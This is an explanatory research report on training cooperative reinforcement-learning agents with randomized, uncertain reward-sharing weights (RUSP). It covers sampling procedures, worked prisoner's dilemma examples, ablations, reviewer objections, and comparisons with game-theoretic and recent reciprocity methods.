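The methods described so far choose weights to suit a particular game, whether by calculation, by trial or during learning. Baker, a researcher at OpenAI, instead proposed randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP), which draws a new reward weight matrix W for every training episode and shows each agent an inaccurate copy of it. Testing then uses the original game, with no shared rewards. The aim is for agents to learn to respond to each other's behavior and to keep doing so when rewards are no longer shared.

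### The sampling procedure

A training episode has six steps:

1. List every way of writing the number of agents as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order. These are its integer partitions. Pick one with equal probability and divide the agents into groups of those sizes.
2. Within each group, draw every weight from U[0,1], the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Set the weights between groups to zero.
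3. Divide each row by its sum, so that every agent's weights add up to one.
4. For every observer k and every entry Wᵢⱼ, draw a separate uncertainty Σᵢⱼᵏ from U[0, σ_max].
5. Show agent k each entry with normally distributed noise of that size added, together with the uncertainty itself.
6. Play the game under its usual rules and train each agent on its mixed reward, r′ = Wr.

Baker describes these choices as rather arbitrary, but they needed little tuning and stayed the same across games. The main setting that varied, σ_max, ranged from 0 (no noise) to 1.

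The reason for hiding the weights comes from a simpler case, in which a team's task changes every episode. If all the members know the task, each can do its part without watching the others, but if only one knows it, the rest have to follow that member's lead. Few games contain a hidden task, but a designer can hide the reward weights in any game. An agent that can't tell whether another is a friend or a rival then has to judge by the other's actions. Each agent's uncertainties are drawn separately, so one agent often knows something that another does not.

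### An episode with five agents

Suppose the draw gives a group of three (agents 1, 2 and 3) and a group of two (agents 4 and 5). The agents play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with Baker's payoffs of R = 2, S = −2, T = 4 and P = 0. In one round, agents 1 and 2 cooperate with each other, agent 3 sits out, and agent 4 cooperates while its partner, agent 5, defects.

| Agent | Numbers drawn | Row of W | Game reward | Training reward |
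|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75 | −2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.05, 0.45 | 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 4 | 3.4 |

Two agents need not put the same weight on each other, so one can get a higher training reward by cooperating while the other gets a higher one by defecting. Agent 4 puts three quarters of its weight on agent 5, which puts only a tenth on agent 4. In this episode, agent 4 cooperated and got a training reward of 2.5. If it had defected, both agents would have earned 0, and its training reward would have been 0. Agent 5 defected and got a training reward of 3.4, but would have got 2 if it had cooperated.

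With σ_max = 0.5, the two agents might see the following values. The uncertainty that goes with each value is in brackets.

| Weight | True value | Agent 4 sees | Agent 5 sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 4's on agent 5 | 0.75 | 0.70 (0.05) | 0.30 (0.40) |
| Agent 5's on agent 4 | 0.10 | 0.55 (0.45) | 0.12 (0.02) |
| Agent 4's on agent 1 | 0 | −0.20 (0.25) | 0.05 (0.10) |

Agent 4 has a good idea of its own weight on agent 5 but a poor one of what agent 5 wants. The value of 0.55 suggests that agent 5 is a friend, but its uncertainty of 0.45 makes it weak evidence, and agent 4 learns more from agent 5's defection. In other episodes, an agent may be just as unsure of its own weights, and so of which outcomes its training reward will favor. It can't work out its weights from its rewards during play, because in the repeated prisoner's dilemma an agent sees only the noisy weights, both players'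 last actions and the current time step.

### How often the weights favor cooperation

Five has seven integer partitions: 5, 4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, 2+2+1, 2+1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1. Every agent is alone in the last one, so one episode in seven is fully selfish. Across all seven, a given agent is alone in 12 of 35 cases, or about 34%. Drawing group sizes instead of individual assignments makes selfish episodes much more common, because only one of the 52 ways to divide five particular agents into groups leaves everybody alone. The share of fully selfish episodes still falls as agents are added, from one in two with two agents to one in 42 with ten.

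With two agents, half of the episodes pair them and half leave both selfish. For these payoffs, cooperation is dominant in a single round once an agent's weight on its partner exceeds 1/3, the threshold derived earlier for the prisoner's dilemma with higher stakes. Let u be the number drawn for the agent's weight on itself and v the number drawn for its weight on its partner. After normalization, the weight on the partner is v/(u + v), which exceeds 1/3 when v is more than half of u. All pairs of u and v in the unit square are equally likely, and the pairs that don't meet this condition form a triangle with an area of 1/4. Cooperation is therefore dominant for a given agent in 3/4 of paired episodes and 3/8 of all episodes. It is dominant for both agents in 9/16 of paired episodes and about 28% of all episodes.

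These fractions are an original calculation, not a result from Baker's paper. They assume that an agent's weight on itself is drawn the same way as its weights on other agents. If that self-weight were fixed at 1 before normalization, the fractions for one agent would be 1/2 and 1/4.

The average weight on the partner is 1/2 in paired episodes and 1/4 over all episodes. An agent with no information about W would therefore lose 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 in expected training reward by cooperating in a single round and gain 4 × 1/4 = 1, so it would do better to defect. Random sharing is too weak on average to make cooperation dominant for such an agent. The agent needs another reason to cooperate, such as a partner that will cooperate in return in a later round.

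### What the noisy weights reveal

The true rows of weights add up to one, but the noisy ones generally don't. A NeurIPS reviewer of Baker's paper asked whether this might bias the agents. The noise averages zero, so each displayed weight is correct on average. Rescaling the noisy rows to add up to one would destroy that property and produce extreme values whenever a row added up to nearly zero.

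An agent should still not treat the weights it sees as exact. True weights lie between 0 and 1, so a displayed weight of −0.2 is too low. True rows also add up to one, so if two agents are paired and one sees its weight on itself precisely, it can work out its weight on its partner, however noisy the displayed value is. Some agents therefore know more about their weights than their separate uncertainties suggest.

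Even moderate noise can hide whether two agents are in the same group. Suppose an agent in a two-agent game sees a weight of 0.3 on its partner, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and has no other information. The chance that it is really alone is about 50%, the same as before it saw the weight. The policy network receives the uncertainty as an input, so it can learn to ignore weights this noisy and rely on more precise ones.

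### The policy, the value function and older opponents

All agents learn by proximal policy optimization. The policy network combines an agent's own observations with those about each other agent, processes each combination separately, and pools the results into a vector of fixed length, so the same design works for any number of agents. The pooled vector passes through an LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries information from one step to the next, so an agent can respond to events before the last move, such as a defection several rounds earlier. For Cleanup and Harvest, Baker used a small image-processing network and placed the noisy weights in extra image channels, at the positions of the other agents.

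A second network, the value function, predicts how much training reward an agent will collect. The agent learns from whether an action turned out better or worse than predicted. In RUSP the value function receives the true W, the other agents' noisy copies of it and their uncertainties, which the policy does not. The agents need only the policy to act, so this information is not used in the test.

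For example, an agent might cooperate with a defector in two episodes that look the same to it, each time receiving a game reward of −2 while the defector receives 4. If the agent's weight on its partner is 0 in the first episode and 0.75 in the second, its training rewards are −2 and 2.5. A value function without access to W could at best predict the average, 0.25, for both. It would be wrong by 2.25 each time because of the random weights, not the agent's action. With access to W, it can predict both rewards correctly.

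*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives a general justification for this practice. It proves that a value function can use any extra signal about the hidden state without changing the expected policy gradient, as long as it also takes the agent's history as input. On average, the extra signal either reduces the variance of the returns that the value function predicts or leaves it unchanged. The proof covers a single agent in a fixed environment, so it applies to one agent's update while the others' policies stay fixed, and does not show which equilibrium several learners will reach.

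During training, each agent also has a 10% chance of acting on an old policy, drawn uniformly from all earlier versions. At least one player uses an old policy in 19% of two-agent episodes and 41% of five-agent episodes, so agents continue to meet behavior that the current policy no longer produces. Baker found the use of old policies very important for stable reciprocity.

Weis and colleagues made partners unpredictable more directly, by using a pool of fixed strategies. Each strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Specifying strategies is easy in the prisoner's dilemma but hard in Cleanup, where a strategy is a long sequence of movements that five numbers can't describe. Random weights and old policies produce varied partners without anyone having to specify how they should play.

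### Testing in the original game

The test sets the reward weights to the identity matrix and every uncertainty to zero. It requires no retraining because the policy takes the weights as input and the training distribution includes the selfish game.

It is an extreme case, though, because the noise in training is rarely close to zero, even though half of two-agent episodes use the identity matrix. A two-agent matrix has four entries, and the chance that all four of an agent's uncertainties fall below a tenth of σ_max is 1 in 10,000. Agents therefore get little practice at being almost certain that everyone is selfish. This may explain why, as Baker mentions without giving data, agents in most environments generally did better when the test showed them the exact identity matrix but told them that their uncertainty was at its maximum. Some of the cooperation in RUSP may therefore depend on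 agents believing that they could be wrong about each other.

### Populations with fixed preferences

Baker lists three differences from earlier training with shared rewards. First, RUSP randomizes the whole matrix of reward weights, while earlier methods used a fixed mixture of an agent's own reward and the group's. Second, it makes agents uncertain about the weights, some more than others. Third, a single policy takes the weights as an input, whereas earlier agents kept the same preferences throughout training, and these could not simply be switched off for a test.

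The closest earlier work is by McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. They trained populations of 30 agents, each with its own policy and a permanent preference, and drew five at a time to play an episode. The preference, which psychologists call Social Value Orientation, is a target angle between an agent's own reward and the average reward of the others:

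Uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |target angle − arctan(others' average / rᵢ)|

An angle of 0° means only the agent receives anything, 45° means an equal division, and 90° means everything goes to the others. An agent loses reward in proportion to how far the actual angle is from its target. Unlike a row of W, this formula doesn't compute a weighted sum of rewards. The angle depends only on how rewards are divided, so everyone earning 1 and everyone earning 10 both match a 45° target. The agent still prefers everyone earning 10, because its own reward is higher.

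McKee and colleagues compared uniform populations, where all agents had the same target, with mixed ones, where the targets varied around a mean. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate apple patches. The equality score is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

| Population | Mean target | HarvestPatch: total | Equality | Cleanup: total | Equality |
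|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

The uniform altruists collected a lot in HarvestPatch, but most of it went to a few agents. Each agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some had to eat them, and a minority did so while the rest worked for the group. Mixed populations had a higher median return than uniform altruists in both games (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). In two mixed populations examined more closely, agents with higher targets cleaned more and were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch.

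This is weak evidence that variety itself helps. The successful mixed populations had a mean of 75°, and no uniform population had that mean. At 45°, the only mean that mixed and uniform populations share, the totals differ little.

Fixed preferences can also fail to teach reciprocity. In a follow-up, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained four agents with fixed angles of −15° (mildly competitive), 0°, 60° and 75°, froze them, and then trained a selfish newcomer against them. In a stag hunt, the newcomer learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In chicken, it learned to do the opposite, which is profitable there. In the prisoner's dilemma, it always defected, because the four frozen agents had learned only to cooperate or defect unconditionally, and defection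 is the best reply to both.

The threshold for sharing may explain why the frozen agents cooperated or defected regardless of their partner. Madhushani and colleagues weighted an agent's own reward by the cosine of its angle and the others' average reward by the sine. At 60° the partner's reward gets 63% of the total weight, and at 75° it gets 79%. In their prisoner's dilemma (R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1), cooperation is dominant in a single round when this share is above 40%. The agents at these two angles therefore had a reason to cooperate with anyone, and the other two had a reason to defect against anyone. RUSP also draws weights on both sides of the threshold, but its agents are often unsure which side they are on, so they still have a reason to watch their partner.

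Learning conditional play did not reliably help the newcomer against unfamiliar partners. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.88 in the stag hunt and 0.70 in chicken, while a newcomer trained against selfish agents scored 0.86 and 0.75.

### Random reward weights in driving simulations

Researchers have since used random, private reward weights on a much larger scale to train simulated drivers. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one network to control up to 150 road users at once for 1.6 billion kilometers. Each road user had its own random weights on goals such as reaching its destination, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. It could see only its own weights, so it had to cope with cautious and reckless drivers without knowing in advance which was which. The policy beat the previous best results on three driving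 benchmarks without training on human driving data. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of randomization, with new weights every episode, to train a teacher for drivers that steer from camera images.

These weights apply to parts of an agent's own reward, not to other agents' rewards, so the results support training with unpredictable partners but not reward sharing. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out that with this method, designers no longer have to tune one reward before training but must search for good weights afterward. RUSP avoids that search because it always uses the identity matrix at test time, but the designer still has to choose the distribution of weights for training.

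### The case against purely cooperative training

Baker objects to the seemingly simpler approach of training for cooperation with a full team reward in every episode, because agents trained this way would never encounter defection. Once deployed, they would face uncooperative people and agents that others had trained carelessly or with bad intentions, and their training would give no indication of how they would respond. For example, an agent might negotiate with another agent whose owner has different aims, or it might assist two people who disagree, in which case it should expect one of them to be uncooperative at times.

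This is a good argument for including defection in training, but not for random weights in particular. A designer could instead train cooperative agents alongside scripted defectors, at least in games where defection is easy to script. RUSP also covers only part of the problem, because its weights are never negative. The most hostile partner an agent meets in training is indifferent to it, so a partner that gains from harming it would still be unfamiliar.

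Baker also considered training agents on records of how people resolve such conflicts. This would probably work in the short term, but might limit agents to what people already do. In the video game StarCraft II, agents that learned from human games and then played against each other became far better than agents that learned from human games alone.

Baker acknowledges that agents that can choose to defect bring risks. A single mistake can lead two players using tit-for-tat into lasting retaliation, and guaranteeing that an agent will defect only when it should is harder than guaranteeing the behavior of one that always cooperates.

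## How uncertain preferences led agents to direct reciprocity

An agent that trains against tit-for-tat learns to cooperate because its partner returns the cooperation. Two selfish agents that train against each other usually end up defecting, and then neither meets a partner that returns cooperation. They therefore get no chance to learn direct reciprocity, which is cooperating with those who cooperated with you and defecting against those who did not.

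Baker illustrates the missing experience with an agent that meets tit-for-tat in half of its games and constant defection in the other half. In Baker's prisoner's dilemma (R = 2, S = −2, T = 4, P = 0), a cooperator always loses 2 and gives its partner 4. If games last ten rounds on average, a selfish agent can expect these totals:

| Agent's strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection | Average |
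|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always cooperate | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | −2 | 9 |

The agent does best by following its partner's lead. Tit-for-tat beats constant defection as soon as more than one partner in nine reciprocates.

### How doubt can teach an agent to react

Random reward weights can supply this variety, and uncertainty about the weights gives agents a reason to pay attention to it. Baker makes this argument in words, and the numbers in the following example are this report's own calculation.

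Suppose agent 1 knows the reward weights exactly, while agent 2 sees weights so noisy that it learns nothing from them. Agent 1 cooperates only if cooperation is dominant for it in a single round. As calculated earlier, cooperation is dominant for it in 3/8 of all two-agent episodes, or 3/4 of those in which the two agents share rewards.

Cooperating changes agent 2's training reward by 6w − 2, where w is its expected weight on agent 1. Before the first move, w is 1/4, too low for cooperation to pay in a single round. What agent 1 does then changes the calculation:

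- If agent 1 cooperates, the two must be sharing rewards. Agent 2's expected weight rises to 1/2, and it now gains 1 by cooperating.
- If agent 1 defects, the probability that they share rewards falls to 1/5. Agent 2's expected weight drops to 1/10, and cooperating would cost it 1.4.

Agent 2 therefore does best by copying agent 1, although nobody has rewarded it for reciprocity.

Copying in turn makes cooperation the best choice for agent 1, even when it is selfish. Cooperating reduces its reward by 2 now but adds 4 in the next round, if there is one. With a 90% chance of another round, the expected gain is 3.6, which is more than the 2 it gives up.

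Once selfish agents cooperate, agent 2 can no longer infer from cooperation that its partner is a friend. Agent 2 still has a reason to cooperate in return, because cooperation is profitable with a partner that reacts to its moves, whatever the weights are. The repeated game can therefore sustain the cooperation that the weights started.

### Doubt about a partner in game theory

Economists had already shown that slight uncertainty about the other player can make cooperation rational. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, backward induction leads two rational players to defect throughout, yet people in experiments often cooperate for a while. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues explained this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) by assuming that one player assigns a small probability δ to the other being able to play only tit-for-tat.

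A rational player then has a reputation to protect. If it defects without provocation, it reveals that it is not a tit-for-tat player, and both players defect for the rest of the game. While many rounds remain, this loss of cooperation outweighs the one-time gain from defecting, so the player does better to imitate tit-for-tat. Its partner expects this and therefore does better to cooperate.

Kreps and colleagues proved that there is an upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects. The limit depends on δ and the payoffs, not on the length of the game. With Baker's payoffs and δ = 0.1, their formula guarantees that the rational player imitates tit-for-tat while more than 82 rounds remain. They note that the limit is loose, so cooperation may last much longer.

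Cooperation can last even if the partner knows that the player is rational and not a tit-for-tat player, as long as the player isn't sure that the partner knows. The player then keeps imitating a tit-for-tat player in the hope of being taken for one, and the partner plays along because it benefits from doing so. Cooperation breaks down early only if the player's rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

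A second model by Kreps and colleagues is closer to RUSP because the players are uncertain about each other's payoffs. Each thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. In one equilibrium, both cooperate until the last few rounds, and either would treat a defection as proof that the other has ordinary payoffs. However, constant defection is also an equilibrium, and if only one player's payoffs are uncertain, both defect throughout.

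RUSP meets the first condition because either agent may be unsure of the other's weights. But it doesn't reproduce the model exactly. With Baker's payoffs, an agent that knows its weights prefers the same move in a single round whatever its partner does, so no agent prefers to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

In Salahshour and Couzin's analysis of altruistic rationality in one-shot games, a player is a conditional cooperator if its weight on its partner is above (T − R)/(T − S) and below (P − S)/(T − S). It returns cooperation but withholds it from a player selfish enough to defect. A player can therefore gain from caring about others, because conditional cooperators will then cooperate with it. Salahshour and Couzin call this rational reciprocity. In their simulated prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, cooperation evolved once R exceeded 4. If S = 0 and P = 1, conditional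 cooperators also become possible only when R exceeds 4.

In Baker's game, both limits equal 1/3, so no player is a conditional cooperator. Rational reciprocity also requires players to know how altruistic their partners are, and RUSP hides this. Any reciprocity in Baker's experiment must therefore come from repeated play and what agents learn from it.

An experiment with people gives the reputation argument some support. Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it seemed to predict behavior well. But neither the model nor this test shows that reinforcement learning will find the cooperative equilibrium.

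### Baker's repeated prisoner's dilemma

In Baker's 2020 experiment, two agents played the prisoner's dilemma with a 10% chance that the game would end after each round. This is equivalent to an endless game in which each round counts 90% as much as the one before, so cooperative equilibria exist even for selfish players. Baker tested whether RUSP would lead learners to one of these equilibria.

Baker trained agents with several noise limits σ_max and compared them with selfish agents that had neither shared rewards nor noise. Each setting had ten independent runs. The tests used the original game and lasted ten rounds. The agents could not know that the tenth round was the last, because training games could continue past it.

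The first test paired each agent with a copy of itself. Selfish agents ended up defecting in every round, while RUSP agents learned to cooperate, and did so sooner when σ_max was higher.

Agents that cooperated with copies of themselves might have cooperated with any partner, so Baker also paired them with one partner that always defected and another that always cooperated. The score was how many more times an agent defected against the defector than against the cooperator. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat would score 9, and an agent that ignored its partner's behavior would score 0. RUSP agents defected more against the defector, which is evidence of reciprocity. Some uncertainty in training was important for keeping this behavior stable.

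Neither fixed partner changes its behavior, so these tests can't show whether the agents forgive. An agent that defects forever after its partner defects once would score as well as one that cooperates again when its partner does.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Baker tested whether the noise had to differ between agents, as it normally does in RUSP. In two variants, the agents had the same uncertainties. They saw separate noisy copies in one variant and the same noisy copy in the other. Standard RUSP and both variants used σ_max = 0.5.

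| What the agents saw | With each other | With a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Separate uncertainties, separate noise | Cooperated | Retaliated |
| Same uncertainties, separate noise | Cooperated | Often kept cooperating |
| Same uncertainties, same noise | Defected | Defected |

The last variant supports the causal argument, because agents did not learn to reciprocate from noise alone. Both agents saw the same noisy weights, so neither had private information about them, and a partner's move gave no new information about whether the two were friends.

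The middle variant shows that separate noise can produce cooperation without much reciprocity. Two agents with equal uncertainties still see different numbers and can learn from each other. But one is never well informed while the other knows almost nothing, so neither has a strong reason to follow the other's lead. This explanation fits the result, but Baker did not test it separately.

#### Equal sharing

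In another experiment, Baker varied how equally teammates shared rewards. At one extreme, the weights came from the usual uniform distribution. At the other, nearly all the numbers drawn were close to 1, so after normalization each teammate's reward counted about equally. Agents learned to reciprocate sooner when the weights varied more and when there was more noise, and they never learned to reciprocate with equal sharing and no noise.

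Baker suggests that varied weights help because they range gradually from values that make cooperation dominant to values that don't. The next table, another original calculation, shows how this could work. It gives how much an agent with each weight on its partner loses by cooperating in one round. The last column gives the reciprocity needed to make up for this loss, which is how much more likely the partner must be to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects.

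| Weight on partner | Loss in the current round | Reciprocity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a weight of 0.3 has reason to cooperate even if its partner reacts only slightly. As agents in such episodes become more responsive, cooperation becomes worthwhile at a weight of 0.2, then at 0.1 and eventually at 0. With equal sharing, the weight is either about 1/2 or exactly 0, so these intermediate steps don't exist. If the agents also know which case they are in, they can cooperate with teammates and defect against everyone else without watching what a partner does.

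For this experiment, Baker counted a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least one more time against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator. This threshold is low, since tit-for-tat would defect 9 more times. The comparison therefore shows when some reciprocity appeared but reveals little about how strong it was.

#### Older opponents

The old policies that Baker mixed into training also helped keep reciprocity stable, probably because they still defect at times and so give agents a reason to retaliate. Agents that always cooperate with each other never need to retaliate and may lose the ability, which would make defection profitable again.

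Self-play with older policies is a common technique and, like uncertain preferences, it makes partners less predictable. Its use here makes it harder to attribute the agents' reciprocity to uncertain preferences alone.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Baker also applied RUSP to two larger games, Cleanup and Harvest, where the results fit the causal argument less well. Selfish agents collected little, while RUSP agents reached totals similar to those of earlier methods, though Baker did not compare them directly because the learning algorithms differed. Uncertainty was unimportant in both games, since agents that knew the random weights exactly did about as well as those that saw them with noise.

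The part of the method that mattered so much in the prisoner's dilemma was therefore unnecessary here. Perhaps this is because shared rewards let agents discover the benefits of cleaning the river and sparing the apples, and the agents kept these habits when the sharing stopped. If so, they might be easy to exploit. Baker reports only the groups' total rewards and no tests against agents that always defect, so the results don't show whether the agents reciprocated.

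A NeurIPS reviewer of Baker's paper asked what distinguishes games where uncertainty matters from those where it doesn't, and whether all the agents shared the cleaning or a few did it for the rest. The published paper answers neither question. The evidence that uncertainty leads to direct reciprocity therefore comes from the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why cooperation survives when agents know they are selfish

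In the tests, each agent sees that it has no stake in its partner's reward and that this information is exact. The same reviewer asked why agents keep cooperating, since training could have taught them that selfish partners defect.

Game theory partly explains why the agents reciprocate. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a selfish agent earns 20 on average by cooperating and only 4 by always defecting, so once both agents reciprocate, neither has a reason to stop in the selfish training episodes. But there are only conjectures about how they first learned to reciprocate in those episodes, which the selfish baseline agents never did.

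The reviewer of Baker's paper offered two possible explanations. The first is that agents may not have met consistently selfish partners in training. The second is that an agent can't see how uncertain its partner is, so it may suspect that the partner still believes they are on the same team. This resembles Kreps and colleagues' argument that cooperation can last as long as the players' selfishness is not common knowledge.

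Baker's own explanation for training with noise also relies on unequal information. In some selfish episodes, one agent knows that it is selfish and the other doesn't. The uninformed agent may cooperate or defect depending on what it sees, so the informed agent encounters the varied behavior that makes reciprocity worth learning. For training without noise, Baker cites the gradual change in the weights.

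When the agents had the same uncertainties but separate noise, an agent with no uncertainty could have inferred that its partner had none either. Agents with no uncertainty still cooperated with each other, so suspecting that the partner is confused can't be their only reason for cooperating, unless the networks failed to make that inference. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents trained without noise regularly saw the exact weights used in the test, so unfamiliarity with certainty can't explain why they kept cooperating.

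The most plausible explanation is that one network plays all episodes, so what it learns in episodes with some reward sharing carries over to similar episodes without it. No experiment has isolated this effect. One way to do so would be to train separate networks for episodes with and without reward sharing.

### Objections from the reviewers

According to the meta-review of Baker's paper, two of the four NeurIPS reviewers considered it ground-breaking and two thought it was not ready for publication. The conference accepted it, but the meta-reviewer urged Baker to provide a theoretical basis and doubted that the experiments had shown how robust the method was.

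The lack of theory remains a fair objection. The 1982 model shows that doubt about payoffs can support cooperation between rational players, and Baker's ablations show that private information matters to learning agents. But no theorem shows that agents trained with random, uncertain weights will learn to reciprocate, or in which games they would.

One reviewer of Baker's paper objected that it tested only one set of payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma. Baker replied that these were the first payoffs tried, and that others would only change how much agents must value the future for cooperation to be an equilibrium. He was right about the equilibria, but the payoffs also affect learning. If a cooperator lost 2 and gave its partner 3 instead of 4, cooperation would be dominant for an agent in two thirds of the episodes with sharing instead of three quarters. A selfish agent would need a reciprocity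 of 0.74 from its partner instead of 0.56. RUSP might still work in that game, but the published results don't show it.

Reviewers also criticized the use of selfish agents as the only baseline, and one suggested comparisons with inequity aversion and reward shaping. Baker answered that no earlier method had claimed to produce both reciprocity and team formation. For direct reciprocity alone, however, he could have compared RUSP with, for example, the opponent-learning method that Foerster and colleagues published in 2017, which had already brought pairs of agents close to full cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Without such a comparison, the experiment shows that RUSP beats selfish training but not whether it beats the alternatives.

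No independent replication of RUSP seems to have been published by December 2026.

### A parallel result with varied partners

The closest support comes from 2026 experiments by Weis and colleagues. Their agents cooperated after training with varied partners whose identities were hidden, but defected once they knew whom they faced. The agents were selfish throughout, so the result suggests that uncertainty about a partner can lead to cooperation even without random reward weights.

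Weis and colleagues also tested a mechanism for it, one step at a time, in games of 100 rounds with ten random seeds:

1. They trained an agent against random fixed strategies. It learned to work out its partner's strategy during the game and adjust to it.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, a way of playing that draws more cooperation from an adaptable partner than it gives back.
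3. They let two extorting agents train against each other. Each pushed the other toward more cooperation, first within games and then across training.

Baker argues that cooperation is profitable because agents react to their partners. Here, the ability to adapt first makes agents exploitable, and cooperation follows when both agents try to exploit this ability in each other. In both accounts, agents must respond to a partner's behavior during the game. Nobody has tested whether RUSP agents also go through an extortion stage.

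### When uncertainty reduced cooperation

Uncertainty can also make agents less cooperative. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained ten agents that met in pairs and played 200 rounds at a time. Each player had 4 coins to keep or contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by a factor f and divided the result equally between the two players. The agents trained on values of f from 0.5 to 3.5. Whatever the other player does, a player earns more by contributing when f is above 2 and by keeping the coins when f is below 2. Between 1 and 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

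In the uncertain condition, agents saw f with normally distributed noise (standard deviation 2). The table shows how often deep Q-learning agents cooperated, averaged over 20 runs.

| f | Exact f | Noisy f | Noisy f and partner's reputation | Noisy f and imagined self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
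| 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Cooperation fell from 0.98 to 0.40 in the game with f = 3.5, which poses no dilemma because an agent always earns more by contributing. In the dilemma with f = 1.5, it fell from 0.78 to 0.16. The initial 0.78 is surprising because defection is dominant in that game. Orzan and colleagues suggest that training on many cooperative games may have influenced play there.

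These results don't contradict Baker's, because these agents could not react to each other. In the basic version, an agent saw only its noisy reading of f, not its partner's moves. It therefore could not learn about the game from its partner's behavior, return cooperation, or punish defection. Baker's agents saw both players' last moves and had a memory.

The noise also left the agents with little information. Averaged over all the training games, contributing brings no net gain or loss. An agent that made the best use of its reading would contribute whenever the reading was above 2, which is 77% of the time at f = 3.5 and 40% at f = 1.5. The agents actually contributed at about half these rates or less, so they also failed to use the information they had.

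Cooperation partly recovered when Orzan and colleagues let agents see whether a partner had a good or bad reputation, rising from 0.16 to 0.33 at f = 1.5 and from 0.40 to 0.65 at f = 3.5. Adding a reward for how well an agent would do against itself raised cooperation further, though cooperation also rose in games where it benefits nobody. The comparison suggests that Baker's argument, that uncertainty can encourage reciprocity, holds only if agents have some view of how others behave.

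### Reciprocity without shared rewards

Several newer methods aim for reciprocity without rewarding agents for what their partners earn. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that ordinary Q-learning is sometimes enough. Their agents remember both players' last moves and can switch from defection to win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects otherwise. Random variation in small batches of experience helps them make this switch.

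This strategy is stable only if an agent loses more than it gains by defecting once. A defector saves c in the current round. Both players defect in the next round, so each loses b − c, and then they return to cooperation. If γ is the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one, the strategy is stable when γ > c/(b − c). With Baker's payoffs, b is 4 and c is 2, so γ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible when agents discount the future. The result is therefore not a simple substitute for RUSP in Baker's game.

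Geng and colleagues also found that tit-for-tat is not a stable outcome for these learners. Against a tit-for-tat partner, an agent that values the future enough does best by always cooperating, so it loses its readiness to punish defection. Past policies may correct this same weakness in RUSP.

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, take another approach and build reciprocity into the reward. They give an agent a bonus for responding in kind to its partner's actions. The agent keeps a running balance of how much its partner has helped or harmed it, minus how much it has already done in return. Its bonus is this balance multiplied by the effect of its own action on the partner's expected return. If the balance is 3, helping the partner by 2 adds 6 to the agent's reward, and harming it by 2 subtracts 6. If the balance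 is −3, the signs reverse.

Zhou and colleagues report that agents rewarded directly for reciprocity led purely selfish learners to mutually beneficial behavior in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Coins. The agents don't share rewards, but in these experiments each can see what the others earn. In RUSP, agents get no direct reward for reciprocity and have to discover it.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require an agent to see its partner's rewards. The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each possible action. It then uses its own value estimates to judge the outcome as if it were in the partner's position, and adds this value, multiplied by a weight, to its own.

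The agent in effect shares an estimated reward, so it has the same weakness as an agent with a fixed prosocial weight. When Morri and colleagues paired such an agent with a selfish learner in a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, it earned an average of 0.7 per round, while the selfish learner earned 3.7.

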